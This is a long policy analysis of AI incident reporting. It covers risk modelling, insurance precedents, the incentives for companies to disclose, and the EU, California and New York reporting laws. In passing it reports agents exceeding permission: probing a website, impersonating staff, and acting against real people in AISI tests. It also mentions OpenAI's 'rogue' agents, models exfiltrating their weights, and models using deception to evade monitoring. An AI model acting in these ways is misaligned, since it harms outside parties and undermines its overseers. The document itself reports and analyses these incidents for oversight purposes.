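Safeguards may also share weaknesses. Suppose an AI agent's own training fails to prevent a harmful action in 1 of 100 cases, and an AI monitor misses 1 of 100 such actions. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in 1 of 10,000 cases. But if the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, it may have the same blind spots. If it misses half of the agent's harmful actions, both safeguards fail in 1 of 200 cases. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, partly because modelling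 correlations is demanding. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45.

Records of smaller accidents can also leave out most of the damage. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, fits their costs to a Pareto distribution, in which losses become rarer only slowly as they get larger. With the fitted values, the expected damage is infinite unless the analyst sets a maximum. To see why, suppose that accidents ten times as costly are only five times as rare. For every 1,000 accidents that cost $1 million, there would be 200 that cost $10 million and 40 that cost $100 million. These groups would cost $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion respectively. An analyst with perfect records of only the first two groups would miss more than half of the damage from all three, and the next group up would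 cost even more.

Nobody knows whether AI losses follow such a pattern, although Touzet and colleagues expect heavy tails, meaning that rare, extreme events make up a large share of the risk. If they are right, reports of small harms could show how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, within the range observed so far. Using those reports to estimate the chance of a catastrophe would mean assuming that the same pattern continues beyond that range.

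Deliberate misuse is even harder to estimate, because an attacker chooses what to do next. If a chatbot refuses a terrorist's request, the terrorist can rephrase it or switch to another model. An attempt with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success has about an 86% chance of working at least once in 2,000 independent tries, and a competent attacker would learn from the failures. A low success rate per attempt therefore keeps the overall risk low only if the number of attempts is limited.

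*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews how insurers have priced catastrophes, describes how past losses can be a very poor guide to future ones when attackers change their methods. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. Earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars without prompting much reaction. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers have done better with cyberattacks, which are also deliberate but much more frequent. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. They succeeded partly because their policies excluded or limited catastrophic losses, so their success is weak evidence that they could price a catastrophe.

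AI also changes faster than data on rare events accumulates. Hunter reported that a decade of precursors had revealed no new ways for reactor components to fail. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in the year it takes to collect the 12 near misses, and the newer agents could fail in new ways. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe generally agreed that modellers should update their estimates both at fixed intervals and when the evidence changes substantially, such as after the release of a much more capable model.

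### Checking the models, and attributing harm to AI

Modellers could partly make up for the missing record of catastrophes by checking their predictions against near misses, but Jackson and colleagues find that few people have documented near misses well. They add that nobody can show that an untested model is valid, and that waiting for the disaster that would test it defeats its purpose.

The workshop's participants did not resolve this, but they proposed testing parts of a risk model separately. For example, researchers can run a randomised trial that gives some novice hackers unrestricted access to an AI model and measure how much it helps them complete a task. They can then compare the result with the figure the risk model assumed for that step. Modellers can also vary their inputs to see which ones change the answer, and check whether different experts' estimates produce the same ranking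 of the most important factors. A risk model that passes these internal checks is consistent and less sensitive to errors in its inputs, but its estimates could still be wrong.

Incident reports could support the same piecemeal testing. Records of blocked actions could show how often a particular safeguard catches a particular mistake, though they would not reveal the probability that an AI agent causes a disaster. That rate is one input to a catastrophe model, and it may be the one experts disagree about most. A reporting duty is therefore more useful for estimating a model's individual inputs than for estimating the overall probability of a catastrophe.

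Reports would be less help in working out how much AI contributed to an incident. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a phishing message and then steals a company's data, the chatbot may have made the theft possible or just saved the criminal an hour. A law could require companies to state which AI system was involved, but they could not state what would have happened without it. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing attacks with and without AI will become harder as AI spreads into operations in ways that are not obvious, because few attacks without AI will remain. They suggest that trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to measure what AI adds.

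Risk models are also incomplete, because a modeller can study only some of the possible routes to disaster, and every omission lowers the estimated total. Wood made the same criticism of the Reactor Safety Study. The workshop's participants suggested that many current AI risk estimates may in effect be lower bounds, which would make them unsuitable for certifying that a system is safe. They can still help a regulator choose between precautions, because two models may give different estimates of yearly damage but show that the same safeguard would reduce it most.

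### Were nuclear insurers better at estimating the risk?

If data on disasters is scarce, estimates have to rely on expert judgement. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives an encouraging example from nuclear insurance. It reports that around 1981 insurers estimated about one accident involving core damage per 400 reactor-years, while the Reactor Safety Study had estimated one per 20,000. According to the paper, a 1992 retrospective study showed that the insurers were more accurate. The paper describes the difference as two orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 50.

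The sources behind the claim are less decisive. The 1 in 400 figure comes from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981), a study of how electricity companies could insure the cost of dismantling reactors. The study derived accident probabilities from operating history, the Reactor Safety Study and the revenue of existing insurance programmes. It therefore inferred the insurers' "estimate" from what they charged. The 1992 study is the NRC memo by Taylor, who made no comparison with insurers and was unsure of the absolute figures.

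Wood provides better evidence. The damage claims from Three Mile Island came to $25 million. For losses of about that size, insurers had charged $1,625 for each $1 million of cover, of which 58% was available to pay claims:

implied probability = ($1,625 × 0.58) ÷ $1,000,000 ≈ 0.00094, or about 1 in 1,060

The Reactor Safety Study implied a 1 in 33,000 chance per reactor-year of an accident of that size, and one had happened after about 500 reactor-years. By that standard, the insurers were too optimistic by a factor of two and the government study by a factor of 66.

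A single accident gives only a rough estimate of the rate, though. One event in 500 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It is strong evidence against 1 in 33,000, but it does not show that the insurers were right.

The longer record supports these estimates less well. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide.

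| | Core damage, per reactor-year | Accident as costly as Three Mile Island, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Inferred from insurers' charges | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,060 |
| Observed | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 (worldwide, to 2012) | 1 in 500 (US, to 1979) |

Compared with the worldwide figures, the insurers' implied rate of core damage was 5 to 12 times too high, and the government's was 4 to 10 times too low. This comparison is rough because it includes foreign designs and decades of later safety improvements, but it doesn't support the claim that only the insurers knew the risk.

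Insurers can also charge high premiums for reasons other than a high estimate of risk. Wood notes that the inference assumes insurers made no unusual profits and wanted no extra payment for uncertainty. Neither assumption is safe, since insurers sold cover through joint pools and faced a risk with little history. The pools' general manager had said that no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover, however unlikely the accident. Insurers also offered only $95 million of cover at the time of the calculation, so their prices did not reflect the risk of the largest disasters.

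The evidence for expert inspection is separate and more modest. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US plants, inspects each site and can add a surcharge for poor engineering. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the pool's ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index compiled by the industry's own institute. This suggests that inspectors can tell better plants from worse ones even with few losses to learn from, though it does not show that they can calculate how often the average plant will suffer a disaster.

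An insurer could inspect AI companies in a similar way, by examining their safeguards and testing their systems, but it would find it harder to check whether its ratings were any good. The nuclear pool's ratings can be compared with a regulator's records of the same plants. Compulsory reports of AI incidents and near misses could allow a similar comparison long before any disaster.

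## Would companies and insurers share the data without a legal duty?

A reporting duty adds only the data that companies would otherwise have kept to themselves. Supporters of compulsory reporting expect this to be a lot of data, because a company that reports an incident bears the legal and reputational harm while its competitors and the public get most of the benefit. But insurers, industry groups and research organisations have sometimes shared incident data without being legally required to. Whether they will do the same for AI depends largely on who else knows about an incident and who can profit from the information.

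### The incentive to stay silent

Suppose ten companies sell similar AI agents, and each has had one near miss that nobody outside the company knows about. Publishing its near miss would cost a company $3 million in legal fees and lost customers, while the lesson would save each of the other nine $1 million. The company gains nothing from its own report because it has already learned the lesson.

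| One company's result | The other nine all report | None of the others reports |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | $9m − $3m = $6m gain | $3m loss |
| It stays silent | $9m gain | $0 |

If all ten companies report, each gains $6 million. But each company does $3 million better by not reporting, whatever the others do, so none of them reports and they all miss that gain. The table also leaves out the safety of customers and bystanders, which no company includes in its accounts.

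A legal duty changes the outcome if the expected penalty for silence is more than $3 million. If the regulator catches one silent company in ten, the fine has to exceed $30 million. With a small fine and no inspections, the companies would still do better to stay silent.

Private arrangements can change the same numbers. If a confidential channel cuts the cost of reporting to almost nothing, companies lose their main reason not to report, though they still gain nothing by doing so. A club that shares lessons only with members who contribute gives companies a stronger motive, because each gains $6 million by joining and nothing by staying out. But the other members can't tell whether a company has shared its worst near miss or a trivial one.

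An insurer may also profit from reports that no company would publish on its own. If it covers the losses of six of the ten companies, a report from one client saves it $5 million on the other five. It could pay that client $3 million in compensation and still be $2 million better off.

### Harms that outsiders can see

A company has more reason to report an incident when someone else is likely to reveal it. Suppose an incident costs the company $3 million if it reports it, $8 million if it is caught hiding it, and nothing if it is never found out. With a 50% chance of exposure, hiding the incident costs an average of $4 million, so the company does better to report it, but with a 10% chance the average falls to $800,000 and the company does better to say nothing.

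Several organisations published incidents voluntarily in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* described three events from October 2026, during an outside evaluation of AI behaviour that involved the company Trajectory Labs. AI agents probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff, but accessed no private data. Organisations will therefore sometimes disclose even a near miss without being required to. However, Epoch AI was the target, and a target has much less to lose by reporting than the organisation whose agents misbehaved.

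AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had more reason to be embarrassed, because it was reporting on agents in its own tests. In July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations on the internet. Few public records of AI incidents include both the number of incidents and the exposure, in this case the number of runs. Anthropic likewise reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, and it later disclosed one that the first search had missed. AISI is a weaker test of the incentive argument, since it has no customers to lose and no competitors who would benefit.

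Commercial relationships can affect when companies disclose incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a problem in one of the testing company's evaluation environments. A customer disclosed the problem first, on 30 July, and Irregular waited to publish its report until all the customers concerned had commented. It also explained that the later disclosures all described the same underlying issue. An analyst who counted each company's announcement as a separate incident would have overstated the number of faults.

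Outsiders can also find incidents without anyone's cooperation. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, used the public records of a web-security service to trace agent activity at least two months older than the incidents already reported. Transluce, the research organisation that published their work, keeps a running list of such findings, *Incident Investigations*. One entry describes agents that appeared to be searching historical newspapers, and lists both the model and its operator as unknown. Outside investigators usually need the operator's logs to explain what they find.

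The record of harms that outsiders can see can therefore improve without compulsion. A legal duty to report would mainly add the cause, the system involved and perhaps an earlier date. It could not make a company report an incident it had not yet noticed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but neither discovered nor disclosed them until months after they happened.

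### Insured losses

Insurers have a financial reason to learn what goes wrong, and anaesthesia is the best example of what they can achieve together. According to Trout and colleagues, rising malpractice premiums in the 1970s led insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists to set up the Closed Claims Project, which pools confidential claims. Analysts used the files to develop safer practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

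Better drugs and monitoring equipment arrived in the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the project. It also helped doctors understand causes more than it helped with calculating rates, because claims files omit operations that went well. Even so, doctors and insurers built a detailed record of serious failures without a law requiring it.

AI insurers could get similar detail through their contracts. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Investigators would reconstruct the agent's inputs, decisions and use of tools, then look for causes in the system's design, the circumstances and the agent's reasoning. They might also ask whether managers had ignored warnings from earlier tests. A company waiting for a $5 million payment would find it hard to refuse, because the insurer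 could withhold the money without having to discover the incident and prove a violation, as a regulator would.

Few AI losses fall under contracts of this kind. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it was in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Some insurers are now excluding AI from those policies, and a business without cover won't file a claim. Even when claims are filed, the people who set prices can take a year or more to learn from them, and many lawsuits end in private settlements.

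Cyber insurance shows how long insurers may take to cooperate. For years each insurer kept its loss data to itself, because an insurer that can price a new risk better than its rivals can earn unusually high profits. US competition law did not prevent sharing, since the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data. Meanwhile, governments required companies to disclose data breaches, beginning with California's notification law of 2003. Major insurers did not form CyberAcuView, which analyses its members' combined data, until 2021.

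Insurers have since gained further sources of data from compulsory reporting, including rules from the US securities regulator and the European Union's NIS2 cybersecurity directive. Trout and colleagues consider these laws a helpful template for AI. They expect the laws to produce more of the data insurers need, but do not measure how much pricing has improved.

They also blame the lack of cooperation for some of the market's weaknesses, such as low limits, unstable premiums and disputed claims. They report that cyber insurance covers only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach. Better data might not have raised that figure much, because insurers also limit cover to protect themselves against an attack that hits many clients at once.

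Even the total cyber losses are uncertain. Trout and colleagues compare $16 billion in premiums with losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, which would mean insurers could pay for less than 0.2% of the losses. But they also estimate that insurance covers between 1% and 10%.

The timing of the two pools suggests that rising premiums prompt insurers to share data. The anaesthesia project followed a rise in premiums, and CyberAcuView appeared during a surge in ransomware that pushed up premiums in 2020 and 2021. If AI insurers behave the same way, they will start pooling data after expensive losses, although it would have been most useful before them.

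Trout and colleagues think AI insurers have less reason than cyber insurers to wait before sharing data. Private data loses its value within months as models change, so hoarding it brings less advantage. Much of it is also less sensitive than cyber data. For example, knowing how often a chatbot invents facts doesn't help an attacker or identify a customer. The second reason is more convincing, because if data goes out of date quickly, rivals also gain less from a shared pool, especially one that depends on slow claims. Some large brokers have nevertheless begun to share information about AI incidents.

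Insurers may also help clients hide damaging information. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes done this to protect clients from lawsuits. A liability insurer has a motive to help because it pays if its client loses in court. For example, if a forensic report would add $10 million to a settlement but save the insurer $2 million on other clients, the insurer would be better off without the report. In cyber insurance, the lawyer sent by the insurer after a breach often hires the forensic investigators, and US law can protect work that a lawyer commissions in preparation for a lawsuit from disclosure.

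This admission carries some weight because Trout's co-authors include staff of several insurers. It also weakens the case for forensic contract terms, which would be most useful after a serious incident, when the temptation to avoid a written record is greatest. Trout and colleagues recommend disclosure laws, as well as changes to liability and to the rules on what courts can make companies hand over.

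Insurers could improve the data on insured losses without being compelled to, because they have the means and the legal freedom to pool their claims records. But they may do so late and share the results only with members. A duty on insurers could address both problems without involving AI companies. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurance regulators encourage or require insurers to report totals for AI cover, possibly including the number of policies, the premiums and the share of premiums paid out in claims. Those totals would help a modeller estimate the overall cost of insured incidents but would not show what caused them.

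### Near misses inside companies

A near miss inside a company produces no claim and often has no outside witness. Confidential reporting is the obvious voluntary solution, and it works in aviation partly because pilots who report their own mistakes get protection from penalties. Trout and colleagues suggest that a US government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation consider running an anonymised database for AI. Developers, deployers, insurers and individual employees could all contribute. Employees may be the most promising source because they don't bear the company's legal costs when they report a near miss, though they may lose their jobs if their employer finds out.

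Trout and colleagues regard anonymity as a solvable engineering problem. It is harder to solve for AI than for aviation, which has many pilots. Three companies supply the models for most deployments, so a reader would often have a one-in-three chance of guessing the developer even from a report with no names. Details of the model and its tools would make the guess easier. Removing them would protect the company, but risk modellers would lose the information they need to work out which step failed.

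Voluntary databases also need the industry to take part. Wei and Heim give the example of the US National Performance of Dams Program, whose directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. By contrast, most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. Dam engineers may find it easier to cooperate because they are not usually competing to sell the same product.

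After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which combines pooled incident data with inspections by people from other plants. A mutual insurer, owned by the companies it covers, rewards good results with lower premiums. Trout and colleagues credit the arrangement with a much better safety culture and fewer serious incidents. It is the strongest precedent for sharing near misses within an industry, because inspectors can look for events that a plant has left out. However, the plants also had to report to the nuclear regulator, so it does not show what operators would have done without a legal duty.

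Information-sharing centres, a looser version of the same idea, let companies in an industry warn one another about security threats, with some legal protection for those who share. The US government's AI Action Plan recommended a centre for AI, but Trout and colleagues say the effort appears to have stalled. Congress has also repeatedly let the law that supports such centres lapse. The proposed centre would have focused on critical infrastructure, so most businesses that use AI agents would have gained little from it.

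Companies occasionally publish internal near misses. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted a voluntary disclosure framework after outsiders had revealed an incident first. Some of the cases it then published came from training runs that outsiders had little chance of observing, which suggests that concern for reputation does not always keep such events secret. But OpenAI remains free to withhold other cases, and those it published may be a small selection. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes.

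Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database, but expect developers to keep embarrassing near misses out of it. They argue that only government can correct the incentives, through disclosure rules or changes to liability. Yet the mandate they recommend covers severe incidents, and the anonymised database they propose is voluntary. Unless "severe" includes events that could have caused great harm but did not, the mandate would leave out the near misses they use to justify it.

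The case for compulsory reporting is strongest for internal near misses, because every private alternative depends on a company revealing something that others can't check. The same secrecy makes a duty to report hard to enforce. If a regulator has a 1 in 100 chance of discovering a hidden near miss, the fine in the earlier example would have to exceed $300 million before reporting became cheaper than hiding it. A reporting law would probably need inspections, mandatory logs or protection for employees who speak up. Without them, it might produce little more data than a voluntary scheme.

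### Usage data

Usage figures are rarely embarrassing by themselves, but they are commercially valuable, and anyone who has them can turn a count of incidents into a failure rate. In theory, competition could make companies publish those rates. Suppose five companies' chatbots give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 harmful replies per million conversations, and customers assume that each company that hasn't published its rate has the average rate of that group. The average is 3 at first, so the companies with rates of 1 and 2 publish to show they are better. The average of the other three is 4, so the company with a rate of 3 publishes too. The company with a rate of 4 follows, and customers can work out that the last one is the worst.

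Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if customers notice which companies publish nothing and can check and compare the figures from the rest. In practice it seems to have stopped early. Researchers had Waymo's mileage but not Cruise's, and by May 2026 Google had not published figures comparable to OpenAI's on conversations about suicide. A company with flattering figures has a reason to publish them, so voluntary usage data may make the industry look safer than it is.

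Insurers can ask for usage figures directly, as some car insurers do when they charge by the mile. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers work with model providers to track how much each client uses AI, and adjust the premium to match. They have anecdotal evidence that a company's usage changes sharply when it moves from trials to full production, so an annual questionnaire could soon be out of date. A client might accept the monitoring in return for a lower premium, and the insurer would be able to measure its claims against the amount of AI use.

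Contracts can therefore replace a legal duty for insured businesses, but they won't cover uninsured companies or people who use chatbots at home. Trout and colleagues also list basic facts that nobody tracks systematically, such as the share of AI agents that depend on the same three model providers. Each provider can count only its own traffic and has commercial reasons to keep that count private. A legal duty may well be the only reliable way to get figures for the whole market, and regulators would have to request them at regular intervals, not just after an incident.

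## What do the laws on AI incident reporting require?

Companies rarely volunteer figures on how much people use their systems, or near misses that nobody outside the company has noticed. The main AI-specific reporting laws do little to change this. They require companies to report severe harm, but they cover few near misses and do not require usage figures. They also do not require authorities to publish individual reports. Some of these laws have not yet taken effect.

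| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty | Who may see the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Authorities; no duty to publish |
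| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Authorities; no duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Authorities; public gets a yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
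| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Authorities; no duty to publish individual reports |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of public generative AI services | Illegal content or illegal use | No fixed number of days | The relevant authorities | Set by other laws | Authorities; no duty to publish |

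### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The duty to report falls mainly on the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. A shop's customer-service agent fits neither category, so Article 73 would not cover the mistaken refund described earlier, however much it cost.

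The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this year's amendments left the definition unchanged. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition covers only harm that has occurred, so it leaves out near misses.

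The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days are maximums, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

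The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule could preserve evidence that journalists never see. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes overwriting training data and modifying log files among its examples of such alterations.

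The Act required the European Commission to issue final guidance by August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November. Its later proposal to amend the Act still listed the guidance as under preparation, and the September draft appears to be the latest version. The draft is not yet binding, but it is the best available evidence of how the Commission would interpret the duty.

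The draft interprets causation broadly. An AI system contributes to a serious incident if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the system's error. If a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis because an AI tool misread a scan, the tool still counts as contributing to any serious harm that results. But the European Commission would exclude harm caused by users' own unexpected errors, and would count only intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse. An investigator may need weeks to decide whether a user's mistake was foreseeable, and two companies could classify the same accident differently.

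Other parts of the draft narrow the duty considerably. Suppose an AI system managing a power grid cuts off a city for two days, and engineers restore supply without rebuilding anything. The disruption is serious but reversible, so the provider would not have to report it as an infrastructure incident, though it would have to report the incident if someone died as a result. The Commission's examples of irreversible disruption include permanent damage to a substation that takes years to replace and the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct. If the provider is unsure after two days, it should send an initial report.

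The EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive has a lower reporting threshold than the AI Act. It requires organisations in important sectors to report incidents that have caused severe operational disruption or were capable of causing it. Organisations may therefore have to report some near misses involving AI to a cybersecurity authority, even though these don't count as serious incidents under the AI Act.

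To qualify under the draft, property damage must leave the property unfit for its purpose and should exceed 5% of the purchase price. There is no minimum loss in euros, so a €5,000 repair could qualify for a €50,000 machine but not for a €200,000 one. This may suit a regulator who wants to know when property has been ruined, but an insurer could not treat the resulting records as a list of all losses above a certain size.

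The rules on infringements of fundamental rights are less clear. The statute does not use the word "serious" for these infringements, but the Commission would limit reports to those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Otherwise, it argues, authorities would receive reports that require no action. Yet its examples of indirect harm include a person who is denied a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flags them as unreliable. That case probably would not be reportable by itself. Many small, similar errors would become reportable only once somebody noticed the pattern, and the public record already fails to reveal such patterns.

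Article 73 also leaves some harms to other laws. For medical devices, and for certain providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, it requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. If an AI diagnostic device contributes to a death, the death should be reported through the medical-device system. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but anyone counting deaths linked to AI in Europe would have to combine several sets of records.

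### How the Digital Omnibus changed the start date

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published amendments to the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that they took effect three days later. The amendments do not mention a new date for Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the original date.

But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays the rules that define which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Parliament and the Council blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to receive most of the reports.

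Until those dates, Article 73 is in force but appears to bind nobody, because it applies only to providers of high-risk systems. The amended transitional rule in Article 111 supports this reading. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the delayed rules begin, including any on sale today, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus does not explicitly state the consequence for incident reports, so a court or the Commission could still interpret it differently.

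Article 26 of the Act requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities. This duty is among the rules that the Omnibus expressly postpones.

The transitional rule will also distort the incident record after the duty begins. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units under the exemption, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppose 1,000 exempt systems cause 100 serious incidents a year. Once providers have significantly changed 200 of these systems, bringing them under the duty, companies will have to report about 20 incidents a year. Once providers have changed 600, companies will have to report about 60. Reports will have tripled with no change in harm, and an analyst could correct for this only by knowing how many systems the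 duty covers.

The Omnibus moves AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main regime and obliges the Commission to add equivalent requirements, including those of Article 73, to the machinery regulation. These should apply by August 2028.

### General-purpose models in the EU

A separate duty covers the models that many AI products are built on. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, says providers of models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus does not change its start date.

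The Act does not set deadlines in days for these reports. Those deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies can choose to sign. Signatories commit to sending an initial report within 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment. Serious cybersecurity breaches include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a model copying its own weights out of the company's control. Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

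These reports should be much more useful to a risk modeller than news articles. Signatories commit to describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. They also commit to include patterns from their monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as data on near misses. But a company that has had 50 near misses and no serious incident has no incident report in which to include that data.

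The Commission has issued a template for these reports. According to act legal, the template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but it is much weaker than the protection Denmark gave its pilots, because it does not promise that the company won't be fined.

### Where European reports go

The Omnibus makes the AI Office, part of the Commission, solely responsible for enforcing the Act against many AI systems built by the same company as their underlying model, and against systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups will report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Other providers will report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred.

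Mengesha and colleagues criticise this arrangement because reports go to different parts of the EU system and no authority has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. They are right that reporting is fragmented, but Article 73 also requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident. The Commission should therefore learn of incidents reported through either channel and could compile a single dataset, though it has no obligation to do so or to let anyone else use the data.

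Confidentiality has exceptions. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the authorities for documents they need. When the AI Office penalises a company under its new powers, it must publish the decision and name the company. The public might therefore learn that one company failed to report an incident, but not hear about incidents that other companies reported properly.

Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and 3% is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. As the earlier example of the ten companies showed, even a fine of this size may fail to deter concealment if regulators rarely check. The European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office ways to check, including inspections and orders to retain data, and it can impose daily penalties on companies that obstruct it.

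### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws cover far fewer companies and mostly far more serious events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

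Sidhu and colleagues set out the four types of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in "death or bodily injury".
- Harm from the "materialisation of a catastrophic risk". SB 53 reserves this term for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
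- "Loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the last type can include a near miss. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft unless someone was hurt. The deception clause excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. This spares developers from reporting every successful safety test, but much of what they know about deceptive models comes from such tests.

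Under the statute, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It need not include logs, the cost of the damage or how much the model was used. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must separately send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

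SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Mengesha and colleagues describe the state laws as having no public disclosure requirement, which is accurate for SB 53's individual reports but does not account for the annual report.

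California can fine only large frontier developers for failing to report, up to $1 million per violation. In the example of the ten companies, reporting a near miss cost $3 million, so the fine would be less than the cost of reporting even if the state caught every offender. A company might still report because it fears the scandal of being caught.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services.

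An earlier version of the bill tied safety incidents to harms on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. This makes reports from the two states easier to compare, because a company can apply the same test in both. But both states will also receive reports of the same events, so adding their totals together would count those events twice.

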